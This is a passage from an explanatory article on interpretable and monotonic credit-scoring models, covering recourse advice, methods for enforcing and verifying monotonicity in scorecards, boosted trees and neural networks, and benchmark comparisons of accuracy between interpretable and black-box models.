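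The paper also identifies models that avoid this problem. Suppose a person can change every feature and the set of approved profiles is convex, meaning that any mixture of two approved profiles is also approved. Each person then has a single nearest approved profile, which moves smoothly as the person's features change. Linear models meet the convexity condition.

Fokkema and colleagues don't discuss monotonic models in general, but we can work out when their impossibility result doesn't apply to them. It never applies with a single feature, because advice to improve that feature is never wrong. With several features, it depends on the limits on what the person can change. If each feature has its own limit, the lender can advise improving all of them as far as possible. By the argument behind the earlier test for recourse, this advice works whenever any advice would, and it changes smoothly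 if the limits do.

Monotonic models can still have this problem if improvements compete for the same time or money. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either an income of $60,000 or savings of $60,000, and applicants can add at most $10,000 to the two combined. An applicant with an income of $51,000 and savings of $49,000 can succeed only by raising their income, while one with the two figures reversed can succeed only by saving more. The advice has to switch from one feature to the other no matter how close the two applicants' figures are to $50,000.

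This example also shows that the theorem applies even to transparent models. The rule fits in one sentence, and an applicant who read it would see both routes at once. A lender with a black box can provide much the same benefit by listing several options, which is one of the workarounds Fokkema and colleagues suggest. If a lender can give only one piece of advice, they think it should prioritize recourse over robustness. That seems right, because advice that doesn't work is worse than advice that jumps.

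### Are post-hoc explanations faithful?

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they can't be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person reading it may not know whether it is wrong in their case. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models, and argues separately that these are seldom much less accurate than black-box models.

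The objection is strong against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one, but much weaker against counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual describes a single altered profile that the model would approve, so the lender can check it by running the model on that profile. If the model approves the profile, the explanation is exactly right about that model.

The check covers only that one profile, but if the model is monotonic in the features that change, the result also holds for anyone who overshoots the target. A lender can therefore give faithful advice about an opaque model, at least until it retrains the model.

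Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer. A true counterfactual about debt doesn't reveal that the model also deducts points for age, or that it adds points for one kind of late payment. Fokkema and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers used post-hoc methods to hide a model's biases. A refused applicant can follow verified advice without learning any of this, so counterfactuals are a much better substitute for readability when the applicant wants to change a decision than when they want to contest it.

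### Who chooses what the applicant hears?

Most refused applicants could get approved in many ways, and the lender decides which to mention. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that this gives decision-makers largely unchecked power. The hypothetical lender could truthfully recommend either a higher income or lower card use. If the lender also issued the card and earned interest on the balance, it would have a reason to recommend the higher income. The applicant could not know that lower card use was also an option.

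To recommend the easiest change, even a well-meaning lender needs to know about the applicant's life, such as whether they could work more hours or have relatives to support. It can guess, and so make a personal choice for the applicant, or it can ask for more private information. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan see a paradox here, because the explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy.

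Listing more options would reduce the lender's power, but it would also reveal more of the model. An applicant told that either $10,000 more income or a 20-point cut in card use would be enough can infer how the lender weighs income against card use. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out this tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model secret. Lenders therefore have a commercial reason to say as little as possible.

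A published scorecard avoids the problem because applicants can do the search themselves, using what they know about their own lives. A lender with a black box could offer something similar by letting applicants test as many hypothetical profiles as they liked. But the lender would have to choose to provide this, and anyone who ran enough tests could build a reasonably accurate copy of the model.

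## How can a model be guaranteed monotonic?

Monotonicity is easiest to guarantee in a scorecard, where the developer only has to give each weight the right sign. It is hardest to establish for an ordinary neural network after training, because no known method can check every such network quickly. In every case, the developer first has to decide which features to constrain and in which direction.

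### Scorecards and additive models

In a linear model, each extra unit of feature j changes the score by the feature's weight, wⱼ. If the developer codes every feature so that higher is better, the model is monotonic in feature j exactly when wⱼ ≥ 0. The developer can guarantee this by requiring wⱼ ≥ 0 when fitting the model.

Constraining the sign of a weight often removes the feature from the model instead of reversing its effect. In the earlier example, a linear regression predicted default from two closely related counts of late payments and gave them weights of about 0.44 and −0.16. If neither weight may be negative, the best-fitting weights are 0.30 and 0. The predicted risk no longer falls as the second count rises, but it doesn't rise either, so an applicant gains nothing by reducing that count alone.

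An additive model has a curve for each feature instead of a weight. When only feature j changes, every other term stays the same and the score changes by fⱼ(x′ⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ). The model is therefore monotonic in feature j exactly when the curve fⱼ never falls, which a plot of the curve shows. Likewise, a scorecard that awards points by income band is monotonic in income exactly when the points never decrease from one band to the next higher one.

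After fitting a curve, developers can correct it with isotonic regression, which finds the closest curve that never falls. Wherever the curve drops from one band to the next, the method replaces both values with their average, weighted by the number of people in each band, and repeats this until no drops remain. Suppose a model gives four income bands 2, 5, 3 and 6 points, and the training data has 300 people in the second band and 100 in the third. The method replaces the 5 and the 3 with (300 × 5 + 100 × 3) / 400 = 4.5, so the bands now get 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 6 points.

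The alternative to editing the curves after fitting is to constrain them during fitting. Garve's *Monotone models*, a GitHub discussion thread, contains a debate about the two approaches between users and developers of InterpretML, a software library for additive models. Several users prefer constraints, arguing that editing a curve only changes the output of a model that has learned something else. One of them also expects constrained fitting to be more accurate. The library now offers both, but its developers almost always recommend editing, unless the modeller is certain that the true relationship is monotonic.

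The main worry about monotonicity constraints is that correlated features can make them ineffective. Suppose the data contains two copies of a feature and the developer constrains only one. The model can add 2 points for each unit of the constrained copy and subtract 3 for each unit of the other. It meets the definition of monotonicity for the constrained copy, but nobody can change one copy without the other, so each one-unit improvement lowers the score by a point. A lender could cause much the same problem by constraining this month's card balance but not last month's.

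The developers point out that this can happen with any type of model, though it is easier to see in an additive one. Constraining both copies prevents it, and the developers agree that applying constraints during fitting is best when every feature must be monotonic. A constraint on one feature therefore offers applicants little protection if the model also uses an unconstrained close substitute.

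Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, and these can break the guarantee even if every curve rises. Suppose the income curve adds 3 points between two bands, but a term for income and debt together takes off 5 points for people with large debts. Those people lose 2 points when their income rises from the lower band to the higher one. To check such a model, the developer takes each step up in income and adds the change in the income curve to the worst possible change in each pair term that includes income. If the total is never negative, the model is monotonic in income.

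### Gradient-boosted trees

Boosting software builds each tree by splitting people into groups, one question at a time. Suppose the model must be monotonically increasing in income, and a split at $50,000 gives a value of −0.2 to people below that level and 0.4 to everyone else. The software can use this split because the higher incomes get the higher value. It would reject a split that did the reverse.

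But checking each split on income isn't enough, because later splits change the values. Suppose the tree next divides both sides by home ownership, which has no constraint, and that each side has equal numbers of renters and owners:

| | Income below $50,000 | Income of $50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Renters** | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| **Owners** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The averages are still −0.2 and 0.4, but a homeowner whose income rises above $50,000 now drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Neither new split is on income, so checking only the income splits would miss the problem.

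The solution is to set a bound halfway between the two values when the tree splits on income. Here the midpoint of −0.2 and 0.4 is 0.1, so every later leaf on the left must have a value of at most 0.1, and every later leaf on the right at least 0.1. Owners with low incomes then get 0.1 instead of 0.2, and no longer lose anything when their income rises. If the tree splits on income again further down, that split adds another bound, and each leaf must satisfy all the bounds above it.

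This works because two people who differ only in income follow the same path through the tree until a split on income separates them. The person with the lower income then goes left, where no leaf value is above the midpoint, and the other goes right, where no leaf value is below it. If no split separates them, they reach the same leaf and get the same value.

The model's score is the sum of the values from all its trees T₁, …, Tₖ, so a rise in income changes it by

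f(x′) − f(x) = [T₁(x′) − T₁(x)] + … + [Tₖ(x′) − Tₖ(x)]

None of these differences is negative, so their total can't be negative either. The guarantee holds even for 1,000 trees, without anyone having to read them. Requiring every tree to be monotonic is stricter than necessary, because a fall in one tree could be harmless if another tree always offset it.

### How the software libraries differ

The midpoint is the default bound in LightGBM, a popular alternative to XGBoost. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows that this bound rules out many monotonic trees. In its example, a first split gives values of 0.3 and 0.6, and a second divides the right side into groups with values of 0.5 and 0.8. Some cases on the left have a true value of 0.7. This is consistent with monotonicity, because the comparable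 cases on the right have 0.8, but the midpoint rule caps the cases on the left at 0.45.

Auguste and colleagues propose two looser rules. The faster one caps the left-hand side at the lowest value currently on the right, which is 0.5 here, and updates the cap whenever a new split changes that value. The slower one tracks which leaves are comparable, so it allows the correct value of 0.7, but it can double the time needed in the worst cases.

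They also suggest discouraging splits on constrained features near the top of a tree, where a bound restricts the most leaves. The software multiplies the benefit of each such split by a factor that depends on its depth. With a setting of 2, the factor is zero for the first two levels, a half for the third and three quarters for the fourth. LightGBM now offers this penalty, along with two methods that are less restrictive than the midpoint. Its documentation warns that the midpoint method, which is the default, over-constrains predictions, so a developer who keeps it may blame monotonicity for a loss of accuracy that the method caused.

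XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, another widely used library, all restrict splits while they build each tree, and all apply constraints only to numerical features, according to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025). Categories such as occupation have no natural order, so there is no direction to constrain. The libraries differ in some details that matter in practice:

- XGBoost can produce needlessly shallow trees with its faster methods of building them. These methods consider only a limited number of places to split, and the constraints may rule out all of them. Its guide suggests allowing more candidates.
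- LightGBM can fit a small linear model in each leaf instead of a single value. It then enforces the constraints when it chooses splits but not when it fits the leaves, so the guarantee no longer holds.
- CatBoost supports constraints only when it trains on a computer's main processor, as CatBoost's *Common parameters* page states, and not on a graphics card.

By default, CatBoost treats a missing value as lower than any recorded one. If income is constrained to help applicants, stating it can never hurt them. But if the model must penalise higher card use, leaving card use blank is at least as good as having the lowest use on record. Applicants may therefore gain by withholding information, even though the model is monotonic in the recorded values.

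All three libraries constrain the features, which may not be the raw data. Tan points out that the guarantee also holds for the raw data if each feature is monotonic in it. For example, if card use rises in any month, neither the six-month average nor the highest monthly use can fall. A model with the right constraints on these two features is therefore monotonic in every monthly figure. Features that measure a recent change in card use don't have this property, as the earlier comparison of two applicants showed.

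### Neural networks with non-negative weights

The simplest monotonic neural network has no negative weights, and each unit applies a fixed function, called an activation, whose output never decreases as the unit's weighted sum increases. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves layer by layer that raising an input to such a network can never lower the score. Features without a monotonicity constraint can have first-layer weights of either sign.

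Developers can keep the weights non-negative without special training methods. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor et al., 2025) describes the common trick of training numbers that can be positive or negative, then using their absolute values or squares as the weights. The method in *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) instead resets negative weights to zero, or to random numbers near zero, after each training step.

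But this guarantee has a serious cost if the network uses ReLU, the most popular activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The graph of ReLU is flat and then rises, so the function is convex, meaning that it bends only upwards. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one. A ReLU network with non-negative weights is therefore convex, however large it is.

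In a convex score, each extra unit of a feature counts for at least as much as the one before. The hypothetical lender's rule for job tenure breaks this pattern, because it awards 4 points a year for five years and nothing after that. If f is convex, its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points:

f(5) ≤ (f(0) + f(10)) / 2

The lender awards 0 points for no years and 20 for five. A convex score that matched those two values would have to award at least 40 points for ten years, but the lender awards only 20. If the network predicted the risk of default instead, it could represent benefits that shrink with each additional year, but not benefits that grow.

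### Networks that can bend both ways

Older designs avoid the problem with an S-shaped activation such as the sigmoid, which bends upwards and then downwards. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* cites a proof that four layers with a step activation can approximate any monotonic function, and the sigmoid resembles a step when its input weights are large. But the sigmoid makes training harder. Training follows the slope of the error, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit that starts there barely learns. The score also has a fixed upper limit, so the network can't continue a trend beyond its training data.

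Min-max networks take a different approach. They calculate many linear functions with non-negative weights, arrange them in groups, take the smallest value in each group and return the largest of those:

f(x) = max over groups of [ min over functions in the group of (w · x + b) ]

Taking a minimum lets the score bend downwards, and taking a maximum lets it bend upwards. The lender's rule for t years in the job needs only one group, because it equals min(4t, 20). With enough groups, a min-max network can approximate any monotonic function. But a single linear function determines the score for any given profile, so each training example adjusts only that function. Tan mentions a smoother version from 2024 that made these networks easier to train. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) introduces another design that can approximate any monotonic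 function, and uses it to prove that systems such as traffic networks stay out of unsafe states.

A third solution keeps ReLU but adds its mirror image, −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), which rises and then stays flat. The tenure rule needs only one such unit:

20 + 4 · min(0, t − 5)

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) built networks from ReLU, its mirror image and a bounded activation, dividing the units in each layer among the three. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that the bounded activation isn't needed. Four layers are enough if their activations alternate between flattening out on the left and flattening out on the right.

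The proof shows how to match any set of examples that is consistent with monotonicity. With the examples ordered from the lowest target score to the highest, the first three layers create one unit for each example, which switches on for exactly those examples whose target is at least as high. The fourth layer adds up the increases from each target to the next. An example with the third-lowest target switches on the first three units, so it gets the lowest target plus two increases, which is its target score. None of the increases is negative, so the weights in the last layer aren't either.

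Surprisingly, ordinary ReLU also works if the weights are all negative or zero instead of positive or zero. In a network with an even number of layers, the reversals cancel out, so the score still never falls. The tenure rule becomes

20 − 4 · ReLU(5 − t)

which gives 12 points for three years and 20 for seven. One ReLU unit with a negative weight on each side does what no ReLU network with non-negative weights can do. It also illustrates a point from *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks*, that a network can be monotonic and still have negative weights. Finding one is therefore no proof that a network breaks the rule.

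Sartor and colleagues use this result to remove the restriction on signs altogether. Each layer separates its weights W into a positive part W⁺ and a negative part W⁻, and calculates

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

where σ is the activation. As x rises, σ(x) can only rise and σ(−x) can only fall. The negative weights turn that fall into a rise, so the output never falls, whatever weights the training produces. On the loan default data, this design and seven other types of monotonic network were all between 64.9% and 65.4% accurate, so the choice among them hardly matters there. The range was much wider on data about heart disease, from 75% for a min-max network to 94% for the new design.

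### Slope limits, lattices and readable networks

Another method, from Kitouni and colleagues (2023), limits how steep the network can be and adds a straight line that is at least as steep. Suppose the network g can never change by more than λ when a feature changes by one unit, a property known as a Lipschitz bound. Then

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the constrained features)

is monotonic in each of those features. If one of them rises by one unit, g falls by at most λ and the line adds λ. To represent the tenure rule with λ = 2, the network would learn to rise by 2 points a year for five years and then fall by 2 points a year. With the line, that gives 4 points a year and then nothing. The method can represent downward and upward bends equally well, but the score can never climb faster than 2λ per unit, so a small λ rules out steep rises.

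A lattice is a table of scores at the points of a grid, with a rule for filling in the values between them. With two features that run from 0 to 1, the grid might have scores of 10 when both are low, 25 when only the first is high, 20 when only the second is high, and 30 when both are high. A person halfway along both features gets the average of the four scores, 21.25. The lattice is monotonic if the score never falls when a feature moves to the next grid point in its favourable direction. In this example, the developer can enforce that with four inequalities. A monotonic curve usually rescales each feature before it enters the lattice. Tan notes that search and ranking systems already use this approach.

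The drawback of lattices is their size. A lattice with two values for each of ten features has 1,024 grid points and needs 5,120 inequalities. Each extra feature doubles the number of grid points and more than doubles the number of inequalities, so developers often combine many small lattices, each with a few features.

Most of these networks are still black boxes, but some are designed to be readable as well as monotonic. Tan mentions monotonic neural additive models, in which a small network learns each curve, for regulated credit scoring. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) constrains a type of network that has a learned curve on every connection instead of a single weight. People can plot each curve, and the monotonicity guarantee holds for all parameter values. However, working out the combined effect of curves across several layers is much harder than reading an additive model.

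### Why penalties give no guarantee

Instead of building monotonicity into a network, a developer can penalise violations during training. A typical version minimises

prediction error + λ · average of max(0, −slope in feature j)

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero wherever the score rises with the feature and positive wherever it falls. This is easy to add to any network and leaves it free to learn any pattern.

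Penalizing monotonicity violations during training makes them less common but doesn't rule them out. A few can remain if they reduce the prediction error enough, and the slope is usually measured only at the profiles in the training data. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* notes that monotonicity may therefore not hold for unfamiliar profiles, so applicants with unusual combinations of features get the least protection. Tan adds that the remaining violations are hard to audit because they depend on the inputs.

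### Checking a network after training

Neural networks trained without any constraint often violate monotonicity. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for up to half of the examples in a dataset on cars' fuel economy, changing the features that should have a monotonic effect could move the prediction in the wrong direction. In the paper's worst result, this was true of as many as 98% of examples.

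We can prove that a trained ReLU network has no monotonicity violations. Each unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its weighted sum through unchanged. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is linear, with a constant slope in each feature. The network is monotonic if no slope has the wrong sign in any combination that some profile can produce. A network with 100 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

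Liu and colleagues (2020) search these combinations using mixed-integer programming, the same broad type of method that Ustun and colleagues use to look for recourse. The solver treats each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and looks for the lowest slope. The network passes if that slope isn't negative. Otherwise, the developer retrains it with a heavier penalty and repeats the check. A network that passes has as firm a guarantee as one with non-negative weights, but the developer has to repeat the check every time the lender retrains it.

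Sivaraman and colleagues instead correct each prediction as the model makes it. For a person with profile x, a solver searches all the profiles that are no better on any constrained feature and the same on the others. The model then gives the person the highest score it finds:

upper envelope(x) = max f(x′), where x′ is no better than x on the constrained features

The upper envelope gives each person the network's highest score among profiles that are equal to or worse than theirs. This is monotonic for any network, because when someone's profile improves, the solver searches all the earlier profiles plus some new ones, so the maximum can't fall. The lower envelope instead gives each person the lowest score among profiles that are at least as good as theirs. If several features have constraints, the solver has to vary them together, because correcting one feature at a time can leave violations.

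The choice of envelope can decide whether an applicant gets a loan. Under the hypothetical lender's altered rule, two to four years in the job earned 12 points and five or more earned none, so the applicant who followed the lender's advice ended up with 33 points. With the upper envelope, they would keep the 12 points and reach 45, just enough for the loan. With the lower envelope, they would stay at 33, and their original score would have been 23 instead of 35. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope fits the training data better, but a lender might reasonably prefer the upper one, which doesn't take points away.

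The correction took a few seconds per prediction on the fuel economy data, while finding the worst violation anywhere in the network for a single feature took 48 minutes. The correction is faster because one of the two profiles it compares is already fixed. A few seconds is acceptable for a loan application, but the time grows with the size of the network.

They also feed the violations back into training. For each training example, the solver finds the worst violations, gives those profiles a label that would make the network more consistent, and adds them to the data. This reduced the number of violations by 62% on average. Because some violations remain, the retrained network still needs an envelope if every prediction has to be monotonic.

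If people outside the lender can't see the model, they can only test it by running it. The bladder cancer study did this by making one feature worse for each patient and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020) search for violations more systematically. They train a decision tree to imitate the black box, use a solver to find violations in the tree, and then test those on the black box. If a violation doesn't occur there, they use the result to improve the tree.

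Passing many tests doesn't prove that a model is monotonic, although a single violation proves that it isn't. If one in every 1,000 pairs of profiles reveals a violation, the chance that 1,000 random tests find none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A search targeted using an imitation of the model has better odds, but it can still miss violations that the imitation doesn't reproduce.

### Why no method can check every network quickly

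Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic in a given feature is co-NP-complete, a result he also credits to his earlier work on rules extracted from networks. Because the problem is in co-NP, there is always a short proof when a network is not monotonic, namely two profiles that it puts in the wrong order, but there may be no short proof that a network is monotonic. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP.

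The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, and the question is whether any set of answers meets them all. Wurm builds a ReLU network g that outputs zero for every input if the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 for some input if it has one. He then adds a feature t, which runs from 0 to 1, and defines

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t)

If the puzzle has no solution, g is always zero, so M is zero for every t. M is then monotonic in t, because a constant score never falls. If the puzzle has a solution, g(z) = 1 for some input z. For that input, M falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1, so M isn't monotonic in t. A fast method for deciding whether such networks are monotonic would therefore also quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution.

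This result covers the worst case. A particular credit model may be small or simple enough to check, and Wurm notes that existing network verification tools can check such models. But a lender can't rely on the check finishing in reasonable time for a large network. The problem is at least as hard for networks with sigmoid activations, which helps explain why verification tools usually handle only piecewise-linear activations.

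Building monotonicity in from the start avoids the problem, because it replaces a question about every possible profile with one about the model's construction. A computer can confirm that a network has no negative weights by looking at each weight once. The following table compares the main options:

| Model or method | Exact guarantee? | What to check | Loss of flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear scorecard** | Yes | Sign of each weight | Features with the wrong sign drop out |
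| **Additive model** | Yes | Each curve, together with any pair terms | Curves can't reverse direction |
| **Boosted trees with bounds** | Yes, for numerical features and single-value leaves | Constraint settings and leaf type | Bounds exclude some monotonic trees, most of all at the midpoint |
| **ReLU network, non-negative weights** | Yes | Sign of each weight | Only convex patterns |
| **Min-max or alternating activations** | Yes | Design of the network and any sign limits | None among monotonic patterns if the network is large enough |
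| **Slope limit plus a line** | Yes | Slope limit | No rise steeper than twice the limit |
| **Lattice** | Yes | Order of neighbouring grid points | Coarse grid, few features per lattice |
| **Penalty during training** | No | Violations in tests | Little |
| **Certification after training** | Yes, if the network passes | Whole network, after every retraining | Only networks that pass, and that a solver can handle |
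| **Envelope around a network** | Yes | A solver's search for every prediction | Any ReLU network, but slower predictions |
| **Black-box testing** | No | As many pairs of profiles as possible | None |

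## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

A black-box model could still be the better choice for applicants if it wrongly refused far fewer of them. On the tabular data that lenders, courts and hospitals use, a well-built interpretable model usually comes close to gradient-boosted trees in accuracy. The newest black-box models have a larger lead over interpretable models than gradient-boosted trees do, and interpretable models are at a much greater disadvantage with text and images.

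### The case against a trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as the number of prior arrests. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short rule list.

The best-known evidence comes from criminal justice. On records from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule CORELS list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. Clerks are also more likely to make a mistake on a long form. If they mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries, as long as the one for COMPAS, has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, chance of containing at least one error.

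This comparison, from the 2010s, shows that a short rule list can match COMPAS, a long proprietary questionnaire. Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, the comparison doesn't show that a rule list can match modern machine learning. However, Rudin cites other studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

The other well-known case is a 2018 challenge by the credit-scoring company FICO, which released its home-equity data and asked researchers for accurate models that they could explain. Rudin's team entered an additive model that people could read in full, and reported that it was as accurate as neural networks. Interpretable models had little accuracy to give up on these data, since even the ordinary XGBoost model that Hossain and colleagues later tested misclassified more than a quarter of the borrowers.

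Rudin also argues that readability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. Benchmarks use the same fixed data for every method, so they can't measure this benefit.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

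*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) offers a theoretical explanation, based on how many models fit a dataset about equally well. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f, f* the best model in a class F, and ε the extra loss that the developer will tolerate. The "Rashomon set" contains every model that is good enough:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Suppose every complex model has a simple model within distance δ. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ, a simple model lies within δ of the ball's centre and is therefore in the set, so it is accurate enough too. A larger set can contain several separate balls, each with its own simple model.

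Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noisy outcomes lead to this situation:

- Noise increases the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong in a share e of cases, the variance of its errors is e(1 − e), which is 0.21 when e is 30% but only about 0.01 when e is 1%.
- With more variance, results on the training data are a worse guide to results on new data.
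- Developers notice this when they test their models, and switch to a simpler class.
- Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, so an even simpler class is likely to contain one as well.

Loan repayment and reoffending fit this description. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one of them falls ill, and no model can predict from the records which one will.

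According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument requires enough noise and a simpler class of models that can represent the complex ones well enough. It can therefore fail when the features determine the outcome almost completely but in a complicated way. Noise isn't always necessary for simpler models to do well, however. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has little noise, yet almost every method does well on it.

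According to the same paper, a simple imitation of an existing black box usually loses accuracy. The black box's scores lack the noise of real repayments, so the imitation has to reproduce every variation in those scores. A lender that wants a readable model should therefore train it on repayments rather than on its old model's scores.

When both conditions hold, the developer still has to find the simple model. Finding the best rule list or scorecard is computationally hard in general, although CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. A model that is simple in the mathematical sense, such as a polynomial of lower degree, may still be hard to read. Someone also has to choose ε, and a difference that researchers consider negligible may be worth millions to a bank.

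### Current benchmarks

*TabArena* (2025) is a continuously updated benchmark of methods for tabular data. Its interpretable methods include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds each feature's curve from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of features.

Its strongest methods are now tabular foundation models, such as the TabPFN series. Developers train these neural networks in advance, mostly on artificial tables. A lender then supplies a table of past borrowers with known outcomes, and the network predicts the outcome for a new applicant without any further training. The prediction is even harder to follow than one from a sum of trees, because it depends on the whole table of past borrowers as well as on the network.

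TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, the difference in ratings predicts how often one method beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings in late October 2026. The results below cover the 38 classification datasets. TabPFN-3.5 used its default settings, while the other methods were tuned as part of the benchmark.

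| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| **TabPFN-3.5** | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| **CatBoost** | 1,391 | 19.2% |
| **XGBoost** | 1,340 | 20.5% |
| **EBM** | 1,268 | 22.7% |
| **Linear model** | 1,027 | 33.1% |

According to these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 67% of datasets and TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97%, though the margin can be tiny. TabArena measures error on yes-or-no outcomes as 1 minus the AUC, so average improvability can be roughly converted to AUC. If CatBoost had an AUC of 0.80 on some dataset, the EBM would have about 0.79, TabPFN-3.5 about 0.82 and the linear model about 0.76. Curves and a few pair terms can therefore recover most of the accuracy that a linear model loses to boosted trees.

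The EBM's result may overstate how accurate a truly readable model can be. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in EBMs are often so irregular that nobody can interpret them or check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

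Additive models are still improving. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report that their new version ranks in the top third of methods on TALENT, another large benchmark. They also compared it with LightGBM on test data that differed from the training data, and found the additive structure was an advantage. This matters to lenders because their applicants change with the economy.

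*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, which includes yes-or-no decisions. A developer who tries only one method may therefore blame interpretability for that method's failings.

Some researchers have also tried to make the foundation models themselves interpretable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) change the last layer so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of past outcomes. The resulting model performed as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan applicant could see which past borrowers counted most, but this wouldn't tell them what to change, because an opaque network still determines which borrowers count as similar.

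### Credit and clinical data

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, each with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers. The table shows average results for some of the methods. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

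| Model | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **TabPFN-3** | 0.764 | 0.125 |
| **CatBoost** | 0.750 | 0.133 |
| **LightGBM** | 0.747 | 0.132 |
| **XGBoost** | 0.725 | 0.135 |
| **Logistic regression** | 0.715 | 0.144 |

TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but usually not by much. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 43% probability that the two are practically equivalent, defined as AUCs within 0.01 of each other. They put the probability that TabPFN-3 is better than logistic regression at 87%.

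Logistic regression is 0.035 behind CatBoost here, but this probably overstates how much accuracy readable models give up. The benchmark includes no additive models. It also prepares the data in a standard way, whereas scorecard developers spend a lot of time grouping values into bands and choosing features. On TabArena, the EBM closes about two thirds to three quarters of the gap between the linear model and CatBoost. If the same were true of credit, a good additive model would be about 0.01 behind CatBoost and more than twice as far behind TabPFN-3, but this is only an extrapolation.

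The gap also depends on the amount of data. When Baesens and colleagues cut the datasets to 750 borrowers, CatBoost's AUC was 0.677 and logistic regression's was 0.673, while the foundation model TabPFN-3 reached 0.700. When they instead removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, logistic regression did slightly better than CatBoost, with 0.689 against 0.683, but TabPFN-3 led with 0.718. A lender with few records or few defaults therefore loses little accuracy by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees, but may lose more by choosing it over a foundation model.

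The choice of model matters more for predicting how much of a loan the lender will lose after a default. On seven datasets, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%.

In the bladder cancer study, logistic regression ranked patients almost as well as unconstrained XGBoost. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets from many fields and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with larger datasets and more features, but their advantage shrank over time.

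### What a gap of 0.01 in AUC means

A gap of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it can affect many people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 2,000 of them would default, and the lender approves the 7,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

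so an AUC of 0.75 requires d = 0.954 and an AUC of 0.76 requires d = 0.999. Setting each threshold to approve exactly 7,000 people gives these results:

| | AUC of 0.75 | AUC of 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defaulters approved** | 832 | 806 |
| **Repayers refused** | 1,832 | 1,806 |

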